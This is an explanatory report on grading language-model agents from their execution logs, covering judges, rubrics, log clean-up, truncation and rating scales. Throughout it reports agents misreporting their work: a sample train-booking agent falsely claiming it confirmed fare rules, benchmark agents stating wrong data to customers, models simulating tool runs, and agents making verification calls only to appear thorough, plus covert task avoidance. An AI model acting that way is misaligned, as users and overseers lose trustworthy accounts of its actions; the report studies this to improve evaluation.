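# Process-based evaluation of language-model agents: grading planning, tool use and plan revision from execution logs

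## What process-based evaluation measures, and why the final result is not enough

Process-based evaluation tests AI agents by grading how they work, alongside or instead of what they finally produce. An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps, calling outside software, reading the results and deciding what to do next. For instance, a customer-service agent might look up an order, read the refund policy, issue a refund and write to the customer. The older kind of test checks only the end state, in this case whether the right refund exists in the database. Process-based evaluation also checks the steps before it. A second language model usually does the checking, because one run can fill hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

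Terms vary across the field, so this report defines them as follows. The execution log is the stored record of a run: messages, visible reasoning, tool calls, tool results and errors. A tool call is a structured request from the agent to outside software, with a tool name and arguments. The trajectory is the ordered sequence of steps in one run, as reconstructed from the log. An outcome score measures whether the final result is right, regardless of how the agent reached it. A process grade measures how the agent worked, and it can apply to a single step, a kind of behaviour such as planning, or the whole trajectory. The judge is the language model that reads the log and assigns the grades, and the rubric is the written criteria and scale it applies. OpenAI calls much the same practice trace grading, which its documentation page *Trace grading* describes as attaching structured scores or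 labels to an agent's "end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls, and reasoning steps".

### A train booking

The following example run is invented and short enough to grade by hand. A user asks an agent for the cheapest refundable train from Paris to Lyon that arrives before noon, and wants the itinerary by email.

1. The agent plans to search for trains, confirm the fare rules, book and send the email.
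2. The search returns train A (60 euros, refundable), train B (45 euros, not refundable) and train C (52 euros, refundable). All three arrive before noon.
3. The agent calls the fare-rules tool, and the call times out.
4. The agent repeats the identical call, which times out again.
5. The agent revises its plan: it will rely on the refund marks in the search results.
6. It books train C.
7. It emails the itinerary.
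8. It tells the user that it "confirmed the fare rules with the operator".

An outcome check would give full marks for the booking on train C and the sent email. The user did get the right ticket, but step 8 is false, since the operator's system never answered. Nobody could discover this from the booking and the closing message alone, because the evidence is in steps 3 and 4 of the log.

Step 5 is harder to grade. The refund marks were the best evidence left, so it was reasonable to rely on them, but a careful agent would have told the user it had done so.

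*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Claude developer Anthropic, uses a similar case to distinguish the outcome from the log. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Checking the database would catch an agent that claims a booking it never made, but not the agent in the train run, which made a real booking and gave a false account of it.

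### From judging answers to judging trajectories

Model judges were first used to grade chat answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used strong models to grade open-ended answers that had no answer key. The models compared two answers, scored one answer alone, or scored it against a reference solution, and their verdicts were checked against about 3,000 expert votes and a similar number of public votes. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. However, some judges favoured whichever answer came first, or the longer one. GPT-4 also accepted wrong maths answers, a weakness that matters for agents. On ten questions, each judged in both orders, it did so in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution and in 3 of 20 with one.

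Tests of tool use developed separately, mostly without judges. T-Eval (Chen and colleagues, 2023) splits the work into six sub-tasks: plan, reason, retrieve, understand, instruct and review. It has 23,305 test cases and averages 5.8 calling steps per query, according to *Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph* (2025). *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that T-Eval grades a plan by matching the tools it names against a reference set, and grades reasoning by how closely the agent's next tool call matches the expected one at each step. The AgentBoard benchmark computes a "progress rate" by comparing the agent's actual trajectory with an expected one. These comparisons take few resources and are repeatable, but someone has to define the correct steps in advance.

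Judges that read logs have since combined the two lines of work. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) distinguishes this task from judging chat, because a judge of prose succeeds by matching human preferences over fluent text, whereas a tool call is structurally right or wrong, and one error can cause others. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) describe a shift from asking whether an output is correct to asking whether a system behaved correctly over time, under uncertainty and within its constraints.

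*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) maps a selection of interactive benchmarks and finds that most still focus on task success. Many record whole trajectories but use them only to decide whether the agent succeeded.

### What an outcome score hides

Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, make the fullest argument against grading only the final result. They draw on medicine and public health, where researchers have long used "process evaluation" to study how an intervention worked in a trial as well as whether it did. They argue that a correct answer can hide behaviour that nobody would accept in a hospital or a law firm. An agent may skip steps, such as answering from a paper's abstract when the task required reading the paper. It may invent tool use, writing as though it had run code or read a website.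 Or it may recall an outdated fact from training when it should have looked up the current one. Any of these habits can produce a right answer once and a wrong one later, and without the log nobody can tell which component failed.

The proposed remedy is a checklist that experts write for each task. The judge receives the full trajectory and answers every question yes or no, with at most a sentence of justification. The compliance score is the share of yes answers, optionally with more weight on riskier steps. The judge must check any claimed tool use against the recorded calls, and must answer no for a step if every tool in it ends in an error. In the train run, the answer to "Did the agent confirm the fare rules?" is no, because both calls timed out.

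Gritta and colleagues tried the method on 15 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for AI assistants, and on five new tasks of their own. They wrote the new tasks because some GAIA answers have leaked onto the web, where an agent can find them without doing the research. Three OpenAI models from 2025 served as agents, with GPT-4.1 as judge for these figures:

| Agent | Weighted compliance, GAIA | Correct answers, GAIA | Weighted compliance, new tasks | Correct answers, new tasks |
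|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6 | 53.3% | 79.8 | 80% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.2 | 33.3% | 79.6 | 60% |
| o3-mini | 44.3 | 40.0% | 39.7 | 40% |

On GAIA, o3-mini answered one more question correctly than GPT-4.1-mini but followed far less of the prescribed procedure. Its logs contained simulated code runs and simulated data gathering. An outcome score alone would have ranked o3-mini higher. The samples are very small, with one of the new tasks worth 20 percentage points of accuracy. The table is therefore better evidence that outcome and process scores can diverge than of how often they do.

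In one task, the model that answered incorrectly received the higher compliance score. The question asked for the points that Formula 1 drivers over 28 scored in a particular race, and its checklist had twelve items. GPT-4.1 answered correctly and scored 84 for compliance, while GPT-4.1-mini answered incorrectly and scored 97. Each seems to have missed a single item. GPT-4.1 added up the points without the code interpreter, and GPT-4.1-mini misidentified the drivers. The 13-point gap would then come entirely from the checklist's weights, with a larger deduction for skipping the interpreter than for misidentifying the drivers. Gritta and colleagues say that the domain expert should choose such weights, but the result still makes it harder to treat a compliance score as a measure of good work.

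Larger samples come from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline and the benchmark compares the final state with the expected one. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, had GPT-5 judge runs by three models, itself included. They multiplied the benchmark's own score, which is 0 or 1, by six further marks that are also 0 or 1:

$$U' = U \cdot I_{pc} \cdot I_{pf} \cdot I_{ec} \cdot I_{df} \cdot I_{intent} \cdot I_{qf}$$

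Here $U$ is the benchmark's verdict. The marks record whether the agent obeyed policy in its actions ($I_{pc}$), described the policy truthfully ($I_{pf}$), made claims about its actions that matched its tool calls ($I_{ec}$, "execution consistency"), reported data that matched the tool results ($I_{df}$, "data faithfulness"), respected the user's wishes and answered the user's questions. If any mark is zero, the run no longer counts as a success. The train run would fail on execution consistency.

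Between 27% and 78% of the successes no longer counted, depending on the model and the domain. In the shop domain, Mistral-Large-3's success rate fell from 0.68 to 0.16 and Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 0.61 to 0.27, which reversed their order. Some of the cases closely resemble the train run. One agent made the right change to a booking but told the customer that the connecting flight left at 5 pm, when the tool result gave 11 pm. Another looked up a customer who falsely claimed Gold membership, got the result "regular", and still described the customer as a Gold member in its handover note to a human colleague. The benchmark gave both runs full marks. Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline cases and upheld about 94% of them, but this check did not cover violations the judge overlooked.

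Figures like these depend on what counts as a violation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58 perfect-score runs (83%) by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, broke at least one procedural rule. One very common breach was sending text and a tool call in the same message, which may not have affected the customer. A rarer breach was doing arithmetic without the mandatory calculator, and the sum in the example given ("$248 + $259 = $507") is correct. Process and outcome scores also diverge in other benchmarks. ParaRecover reports high task success alongside weak plan revision, and MultiAgentBench reports high coordination grades alongside failed tasks.

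### The case against grading the route

Most tasks have more than one good solution, and a grader that accepts only one will mark down the others. Anthropic reports that, in its own work, checking for a set sequence of tool calls proved "too rigid", because agents regularly found valid approaches that the test's designers had not anticipated. It advises that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took".

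*DynSTEER* (2026) makes the same criticism of trajectory evaluators in general, most of which rely on a single reference path. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) measured the problem directly in a neighbouring field, the grading of worked solutions to science and maths problems with images. It scored the same model solution against several correct reference solutions, and the process scores differed substantially depending only on which reference it used. Its remedy was to supply several references and accept a match with any of them, which helps when there are few enough good routes to write down.

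The checklists of Gritta and colleagues can also penalize an agent for taking a valid path. They designed the checklists to allow flexible paths, which they call "a tricky balancing act", but one checklist requires the agent to read a paper at one exact web address. An agent that read the same paper somewhere else would lose the point.

Process grades may also be too easy to earn. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) compared a strict check of the final result with a judge's rubric scores. Only 47 of 792 trajectories (5.9%) passed the check, while 725 of 770 (94.2%) received a rubric score above zero. A score above zero is a low bar, and partial work can reasonably earn partial credit. Within the same task, higher rubric scores correlated modestly with success (0.34). Some of the credit may have gone to sound alternative analyses and some to errors, but experts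 would have to read the trajectories to determine how much. Xuan and colleagues add that agents may come to optimise for superficial signals in the trajectory. For example, an agent can make a verification call to appear thorough and then ignore the result.

Outcome checks can also mark acceptable results as wrong. In one airline run that Cao and colleagues examined, the agent correctly refused a forbidden cancellation and then offered the customer a new booking, which policy allowed. The customer accepted, but the simulation ended before the agent could book. The benchmark recorded a success, but it would have recorded a failure had the booking gone through, because its check treated any change to the database as an error. Anthropic describes how Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a τ²-bench flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the policy that served the user better than the expected answer.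 The airline might not have accepted that solution. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, the same model's score rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed faults in the grading and the tasks and gave the agent a less restrictive set-up. The original grading had, for example, rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…".

So rigidity is a fault of the specification, and it can make either kind of grade inaccurate. The objection does rule out treating one reference trajectory as the definition of good work, but it has much less force against requirements that every acceptable route must meet. In the train run, the agent can check the fare rules before or after comparing prices, so a grader that insisted on one order would be wrong. On any route, though, the agent must not claim a confirmation it never received. Anthropic's own sample test for a refund agent includes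 such requirements: the agent must verify the customer's identity, keep the refund to $100 or less, and base its reply on what the policy tool returned.

### Which grade for which claim

Xuan and colleagues argue that the choice between grading the outcome and grading the process depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. If the claim is that an agent completes tasks, and a program or an expert can check the result, the outcome score is the right measure and a process grade cannot replace it. Software with good tests is a clear example, but even there a patch can pass the tests and be too brittle to maintain. Anthropic suggests grading the log as well once the pass-or-fail tests exist.

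Process grades are necessary when a rule governs how the agent does the task. A refund without an identity check is a failure even if the money reaches the right customer, since the next caller may be an impostor. OpenAI gives the example of a business recommendation that looks plausible until someone reads the log and finds that the system bypassed a required review. Process grades are also needed when people will act on what the agent says about its own work, as the user in the train run might. For open-ended research, they are often the only grades available, since the answer may change from month to month or experts may disagree about whether a report is complete.

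Process-based evaluation is more commonly used for diagnosis. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026), both Google engineers, describe teams that see a benchmark score move by a few points and don't know why. They recommend small tests of observable behaviour, such as whether a coding agent runs the validator after editing a build file. They would make these tests strict for simple tasks with one best solution. For complex tasks, they advise against enforcing any sequence of tools and would have a judge decide whether the chosen steps solved the problem safely. They also keep the end-to-end benchmark.

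When both kinds of grade matter, Xuan and colleagues want them reported separately, with risk as a third entry, because a single combined score would not show the result for each. The report on the train run would then list a pass for the ticket and the email, and a failure for the false statement in step 8.

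## Preparing the execution log for a judge

The train run took up eight numbered lines. A real agent's software would have stored it as nested records with much of the text repeated, and an evaluator has to convert those records into a log that a judge can read and cite. This conversion affects the grades because the judge can grade only what the log includes.

### What the log contains

Most logging software divides a run into spans, each of which records one unit of activity, such as a call to the model or to a tool, with its input and output. The span for the whole agent contains the spans for its model calls and tool calls. If the agent starts a sub-agent (a second agent that takes on part of the task), the first agent's span also contains the sub-agent's spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software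 does, defines a name and fields for each kind of span, including the model, the token counts and the type of any error. In the train run, the span for step 3 would hold the request to the fare-rules tool and the error type "timeout".

*Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking judges of agent runs, represents the trajectory as one flat list of messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Converting the tree to this list requires decisions about order, because sub-agents may work at the same time. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, point out that the shape of the tree depends on the logging set-up as well as the agent.

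OpenTelemetry makes recording the text of the conversation optional. A team that leaves it off still gets token counts and errors, which may be enough to find a faulty tool, but a judge can't use them to check whether the agent's statements were true.

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several partners, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe the usual clean-up: filter out incomplete runs, remove personal information and put all logs into one format. They let the treatment of incomplete runs depend on the purpose of the analysis. If the runs in which the agent got stuck are also the ones that ran out of time, dropping them will make the agent look better than it is.

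Some fields must be removed from the log because they give away the answer. *BLADE* (2026) tests methods for finding the step that caused a failure, partly on runs into which researchers had injected an error. One of the agent systems, Magentic-One, kept a ledger with a copy of each instruction. In 636 of 811 runs, the injected step was the only one that differed from its copy, so a judge could have found the error by comparing the steps with their copies. *BLADE* therefore deletes the ledger entries before any method reads the run. For a similar reason, *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, gives the judge the facts that its checking program found but removes the program's verdicts.

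### Repeated history and step numbers

Agent software commonly sends the model the whole conversation so far with every call. OpenTelemetry's input field stores that history, so the user's first message appears in the log again and again. If each of $n$ calls adds $k$ tokens to the conversation, the log stores

$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens of history. A run of 50 calls that each add 1,000 tokens contains 50,000 tokens of new material, but its log holds 1,275,000. The remedy is to keep each message once, where it first appeared.

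Tool results also repeat, for instance when an agent opens the same web page twice. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents LiteTrajEval, a system Huawei uses to grade its own agents. LiteTrajEval replaces the second copy of a result with a short pointer to the first but keeps the step itself, with its input, type and status. In the train run, steps 3 and 4 are identical, and deleting step 4 as a duplicate would remove the evidence that the agent repeated a failed call without changing anything. *ClawTrace* (2026) condenses a session to a card that explicitly lists near-identical calls as redundant, such as two reads of the same spreadsheet.

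The evaluator then numbers each remaining step. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, an open-source library for analysing agent logs, numbers the messages before the judge reads them, then extracts the references from the judge's explanation. Dubois and colleagues recommend making judges cite passages because judges sometimes report content that is clearly not in the log. The numbers should stay the same if the evaluator later removes text. *BLADE* leaves the identifiers unchanged when it shortens an event, so a reader can look up the cited step in the full log.

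A program can check that a cited step exists, and *MTVA-Bench* does so before computing any score. This check is useful because a judge may cite a step that is not in the log. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge reported 44 times that a run had stopped too early. It cited the correct step, the last one executed, in only 6 of those reports. In 18 it cited the missing step that should have come next, and in the other 20 it cited either an earlier step or a step number that was not in the trajectory.

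Judges also give verdicts on passages they haven't finished reading. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) had a judge decide whether agents used stored memories. It sent 949 of 15,271 verdicts back for a second look, and in 627 of those the judge had answered before reading the whole relevant passage. The second look seldom changed the verdict or anything else in the answer. Of the 809 first answers that the software could parse, 17 changed in any respect. A valid citation proves only that the evidence exists, and the judge may still have misread it.

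### Shortening a log that is too long

After the clean-up, a log may still exceed the judge's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Some traces in the TRAIL benchmark are too long for a judge to read in a single call. Models also tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input. One solution is to split the log and judge the parts, which Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* supports. This works for errors visible in a single tool call, such as a timeout. But a judge that read step 8 of the train run without steps 3 and 4 could not tell that the statement was false. Madvil and colleagues judge spans separately and also assess the run as a whole. In one of their examples, judging the spans separately did not reveal that the agent had failed to adapt after repeated errors.

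The alternative is to shorten the log. *BLADE* keeps only the beginning and end of long events, which was necessary in just 22 of 995 runs. *Our Own Jev* (2026) cuts much more, using a script to reduce each session to the first 200 characters of the request, counts of turns, tool calls and errors, the tools used and a few flags, such as whether a test ran. This may be enough to sort sessions by subject, but the summary of the train run would show five tool calls with two errors and omit the false statement.

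LiteTrajEval lies between these and spends its space where trouble seems likely. Beforehand, a language model reads a sample of past tool outputs and other step outputs and writes rules for recognising suspicious ones. During grading, the rules mark each step "warning" or "error", and any step that matches no rule counts as "ok". Each status has a minimum length $M$, lowest for "ok" and highest for "error". If step $i$ has an output of $\ell_i$ characters, its floor is

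$$m_i = \min(\ell_i, M_{\text{status}})$$

and its final length must lie between $m_i$ and $\ell_i$. The system starts with every output at full length. If the log is over budget, it takes the longest "ok" outputs and shortens them until they are level with the next longest, then shortens those together, and so on until the log fits or every "ok" output has reached its floor. Only then does it turn to "warning" outputs, and after them to "error" outputs.

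Suppose, using invented numbers, that the train run has to fit 11,000 characters of tool output, with a minimum of 1,000 for "ok" and 4,000 for "error".

| Tool output | Status | Full length | After the first cut | Final length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train search | ok | 12,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Booking | ok | 6,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Email | ok | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Two timeouts | error | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
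| Total | | 21,000 | 15,000 | 11,000 |

The system shortens the search results to the length of the booking record, then shortens both together. The timeout outputs are already below the length at which shortening stops, so they stay whole. If the budget were under 4,000, the system would shorten all three "ok" outputs to 1,000 characters and then, with nothing left to shorten, truncate the text.

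Within a shortened output, LiteTrajEval picks passages one at a time. From the candidates $u$ it chooses the one with the highest value of

$$\lambda \cdot \text{sim}(u, a_i) - (1-\lambda) \cdot \max_{v \in S_i} \text{sim}(u, v)$$

where $a_i$ is a reference text built from the task and the step's input, $S_i$ is the set of passages already chosen, sim measures similarity and $\lambda$ sets the balance. So a passage gains from resembling the task and loses from resembling what is already there.

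Such a rule would probably keep the word "refundable" but might well drop a footnote saying that the refund marks are updated once a week, which would make the agent's decision in step 5 to rely on them look better than it was. The tiers can also miss important outputs, because the rules flag suspicious outputs and many mistakes produce normal ones. In one retail run, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose and the agent cancelled the entire order. The tool did exactly what the agent had asked. Used alone, the rules flagged something in 25 of 44 failed Magentic-One runs and 9 of 29 failed retail runs. In the other failed runs, the decisive output was probably in the tier that the system cuts first.

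Phan and colleagues still got good results when they compared LiteTrajEval with AgentRx, an earlier system that makes several model calls per run, using GPT-5-mini as judge in both. On Magentic-One, LiteTrajEval flagged a step within three steps of 64 of the 77 failures that human annotators had marked, and AgentRx did so for 35. Judging all 73 runs cost $0.42 with LiteTrajEval and $2.46 with AgentRx. However, the accuracy measure does not penalize flagging extra steps, and in the garden-hose run LiteTrajEval flagged three steps where AgentRx flagged one. The average retail log, at about 36,000 characters, was well within the budget of 50,000, so the Magentic-One logs (83,000 on average, 361,000 at most) are a better test of the cutting. Phan and colleagues did not run the same judge on the uncut logs, which would have shown how much the cutting loses.

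### Transect

Some runs are so long that even the judge's output is a lot to read. On 7 October 2026, AISI released *Transect*, an open-source package for such runs, built on Inspect Scout. It turns a log into an interactive report in which a human reviewer can follow the run and check each of the judge's labels. The accompanying paper, also called *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), describes five stages.

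1. Ingest converts the log to a common format and numbers each model output as one turn.
2. Select chooses the task and the attempts at it. Unless told otherwise, Transect takes the earliest successful attempt, so anyone studying failures has to change the setting.
3. Scan extracts the information.
4. Store puts the results into tables.
5. Render builds the report, with links from labels and events to the turns they came from.

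Two kinds of program scan the log. Structural scanners extract what the log already records, such as token use, messages from human operators and the points where a sub-agent started. They don't call a model, so their errors come from bugs or gaps in the log. Judged scanners use a language model to classify what the agent was doing, so they can make any error a judge can make.

For the built-in judged scanners, the analyst lists and defines the permitted labels beforehand in a file shared by a family of evaluations. Without a fixed list, a judge might call the same activity "debugging" in one run and "fixing errors" in the next, making the runs hard to compare. Transect adds "none of the above" to the list because a judge forced to choose among unsuitable labels may choose the same wrong one every time. The scanner that divides a run into phases works from message excerpts of up to 300 characters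 by default. Some turns are not read by a judge and take their labels from the surrounding turns, and the tables record which turns these are.

Pilditch and colleagues tried Transect on a single research project by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7. The agent received a brief based on an unpublished machine-learning paper. It had to develop a method for detecting when changes in the data would make one type of classifier less accurate, and write a paper about the method. The main agent, or orchestrator, made 554 tool calls and started sub-agents 79 times. It received 57 messages from a human operator and went through 8 context compactions, in which the software shortens its history to make room. The run generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them in delegated work.

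The agent spent a long stretch at the start of the run sorting out permissions and tools, and the operator sent many of their messages during this time. The agent then did most of its reading of earlier research. In the middle of the run, it alternated between building benchmarks, evaluating models and trying to falsify the method. It spent the last part writing and reviewing its own work.

Very little of the run appeared to involve generating ideas. The judge labelled 2 of the orchestrator's 580 outputs as hypothesising, 27 as interpreting evidence and 56 as reflecting. Token use shows a similar pattern. Counting new input as well as generated text, the run used 14.5 million tokens, including 7.8 million for self-review, 2.9 million for writing the manuscript and about 22,000 for coming up with solutions.

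The count of two hypothesising outputs is uncertain. Each output received only one main label, so a hypothesis formed in the middle of a reflection would not be counted, as Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge. The labels also covered only the orchestrator's outputs, although most of the text came from sub-agents and both hypothesising outputs handed the work to a sub-agent. The judge was again Claude Opus 4.7. It labelled each output five times and gave the same label every time for 81.7% of them, so it was fairly consistent, but human experts did not label the run to check whether it was right.

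A search of three publication databases, which needed no judge, confirmed 20 of the 46 references in the agent's paper and found matching titles for another 8, leaving 18 unconfirmed. In the human paper, 4 of 69 remained unconfirmed. A missing entry doesn't prove that the agent invented a reference, but somebody would have to check all 18.

### What a log cannot show

An agent can follow a plan it never writes down. The log then shows only the actions, and the judge must infer any plan it describes from them. The evaluation framework Agent GPA does not use its plan judges when no plan is visible.

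A log can contain the agent's full reasoning, a summary or only a redacted block, so reasoning may be missing even when the agent produced it. Meridian Labs (2026) changed Scout in April to show judges which of these they have. If the train run's log lacked the reasoning, step 5 would disappear, and the log would go straight from a second timeout to a booking. A judge could not tell whether the agent had weighed the refund marks or forgotten the fare rules.

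Compaction causes the opposite problem, because the judge may see more than the agent did. One compaction method in AISI's evaluation software clears old reasoning from the agent's history, then old tool results. If the log keeps the full text, a judge may blame the agent for ignoring a result that was no longer in its context. Transect marks compactions on its timeline, which at least gives a reviewer the chance to notice.

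The log may record the orchestrator's instructions to a sub-agent more fully than what the sub-agent did. Transect labels sub-agents by their instructions, so if one is told to survey the literature but spends its time debugging, its work is still labeled a literature survey. An experimental setting adds a short digest of what the sub-agent did. In the research run, Pilditch and colleagues traced 922 cases in which one agent session accessed a file that another had written, two-thirds of them in the manuscript folder. The purpose of the access remained unclear in 558 cases. Even where the purpose was clear, opening a file of review comments doesn't show that the agent acted on them.

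### The analyst's choices

Evaluators have to choose the judge model, the rubric and whether the judge grades single calls, turns or whole runs. Each choice can be defensible and still change the result. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, an agent did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking exercises. They suspected that it was refusing parts of the work and searched its messages for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". The search found a few cases, but reading the logs turned up clear refusals with none of those words. They switched to a model judge with four categories, including one for an agent that avoids the task without saying so. They gave the judge whole runs because some agents refused at first and complied later, so a judge that stopped at the first refusal would have produced a different count.

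Pilditch and colleagues worry that such choices can together produce findings that nobody can reproduce. They want analysts to keep the original logs, the list of runs selected, the label definitions, the judge settings and the software versions. They also advise fixing the labels before comparing runs, and testing them on logs that weren't used to write them. Transect stores the individual judgements and can rebuild a report from them without calling a model. A second analyst can then see which judge assigned each label and dispute the label.

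Records let an evaluator change one choice and see how the results change, though they can't show that a rubric was good. Transect includes a tool that replaces label names with neutral codes and keeps the definitions. If the grades shift by more than they do between ordinary repeats, the judge may be reacting more to the word "hypothesising" than to its definition. Each repeat needs new responses from the judge for this comparison to work. Transect saves responses and may reuse them when someone runs the same analysis again, in which case the two sets of labels will match perfectly because they come from the same responses.

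## Rating scales, anchors and how grades are combined

Transect labels an agent's actions by kind, such as debugging or reflecting. To grade the actions as well, an evaluator has to decide how many levels the judge may choose from, what each level means and how to combine several grades into one.

### From two levels to a hundred

The simplest scale is pass or fail. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that run errands on a simulated personal computer, and gives each of its 184 tasks a list of pass-or-fail criteria. The format comes from Odysseys, an earlier benchmark of long web tasks. The judge gets one criterion at a time, along with the agent's whole action history and every screenshot. Each task has 3 to 13 criteria, so an agent can earn partial credit.

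Step 5 of the train run, where the agent fell back on the refund marks, needs two such criteria. The agent passes the first because it found reasonable evidence to replace the fare rules, and fails the second because it didn't tell the user about the substitution. Anyone reading the result can see what was missing, but somebody has to think of both criteria beforehand.

A three-level scale lets the judge give partial credit within one criterion. *PersonalPlan* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2026), whose system plans programming lessons, uses such a scale to check whether a lesson gives away the answer at the start. A plan earns 1 for no leak, 0.5 for a partial leak and 0 for a full one. The 0.5 reflects the evaluator's decision that a partial leak is half as bad as a full one, rather than a measurement.

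A four-point scale, such as 0 to 3, has no middle grade, so a judge must put a mixed performance in the upper or lower half. A five-point scale has a middle grade and leaves room to separate a flawless run from one with a small fault. A ten-point scale, or a continuous one from 0 to 1, allows finer grades, but hardly anyone could say what an agent must do to score 0.74 rather than 0.72.

### Anchors

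An anchor describes the behaviour that earns a particular point on the scale. "3: the plan is adequate" is a bad anchor because two judges can disagree about what is adequate and can't use the log to settle the disagreement.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a better example. It presents a benchmark of paired trajectories that tests how well judges pick the better one. In its planning rubric, a 4 is for a correct and complete run with a minor inefficiency, such as one or two redundant calls. A call is redundant if it repeats an earlier, successful call with effectively the same arguments when that call already returned the information, so a judge can count redundant calls. The repeated call in step 4 of the train run would not count as redundant, because the earlier call had failed. A separate rubric for error recovery covers that kind of retry.

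The planning rubric is vaguer about a 3, which goes to an agent that did the main task but with "notable issues", such as significant redundancy or a minor loss of context. One or two redundant calls earn a 4, but it is unclear whether three count as significant. An agent that wasted calls and an agent that forgot something can also both get a 3, so a developer can't tell from the grade alone what to fix. The ends of a scale are easier to describe because everything went right at the top and something specific went badly wrong at the bottom. In the middle, the evaluator has to weigh different kinds of fault against each other.

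Wen and colleagues describe concrete behaviour only for scores of 5, 3 and 1, and treat 2 and 4 as interpolations. To grade how well a plan fits the learner, they count failed conditions instead of describing behaviour. A plan scores 5 if every condition holds, 3 if one fails, and 1 if two or more fail. This makes the middle score unambiguous, but it reduces the scale to three levels and gives every condition equal weight.

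A badly chosen midpoint can mislead a model used as a judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent models rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 or so for toxicity. They compared these ratings with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people, who had used a 1–7 scale. One of the models' scales ran from −3 to 3. This suits sentiment, where 0 means neutral, but for toxicity 0 was supposed to mean halfway to the worst, and the models probably treated it as harmless. After conversion to the 1–7 scale, their toxicity ratings were 0.31 points too high on average, whereas the typical bias on the other scales was between 0.10 and 0.13. Longer prompts with a written anchor for every point reduced this bias. They helped less on the other scales, where they lowered the average toxicity bias only from 0.14 to 0.11.

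### The same five points with different numbers

A judge that graded only by the anchors would choose the same level whether the five levels were numbered 1 to 5 or 3 to 7. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether numbering matters on 1,600 news summaries that people had already scored. Small open models graded each summary on a five-point scale numbered in four ways. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the models' coherence scores and the human ones, which is 1 if both put the summaries in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

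| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

Fujinuma calls this score-range bias. The judges favour particular digits. On the 2–6 scale, Llama models kept answering 4 and the smaller Qwen models kept answering 2. Some of those 2s may be an artefact, because the procedure assigned the lowest score whenever it couldn't parse an answer. But the Qwen models also leaned towards 2 on the 0–4 scale, where 2 is the middle score, based on the probabilities they gave each digit.

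Models from the same family tend to share the habit, which suggests a correction. For each possible score, the software takes the log-probability from the main judge and subtracts a weighted log-probability from a smaller relative:

$$\log p_{\text{main}} - \lambda \log p_{\text{small}}$$

When both models favour the same digit, part of that bias cancels out. For Qwen 14B, paired with a related 3B model, the correlation on the 2–6 scale rose from 0.31 to 0.43. On the 1–5 scale it barely changed (0.468 to 0.470), so someone using that judge could get the same benefit by numbering the points from 1 to 5. But Llama 8B did best on 3–7, so no single numbering was best for every model. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, so the results can't show how strongly current frontier models favour particular digits.

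### How long a scale should be

Two studies from 2026 compared scales of different lengths, and their results seem to conflict. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models score 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls as differences between graders grow relative to differences between items.

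| Scale | Among people | Among models | People and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

The average model score was closest to the average human score on the 0–5 scale and furthest from it on 0–10. However, the models agreed with each other slightly better on 0–10 than on the other scales. The human graders, mainly the men, were less consistent on 0–10. Agreement among the six male graders fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while agreement among the six women stayed at about 0.93. A few human graders may therefore account for much of the dip. The best scale also varied by benchmark. The 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench, which consists of open-ended questions, but 25 items per benchmark is too few to support a firm conclusion.

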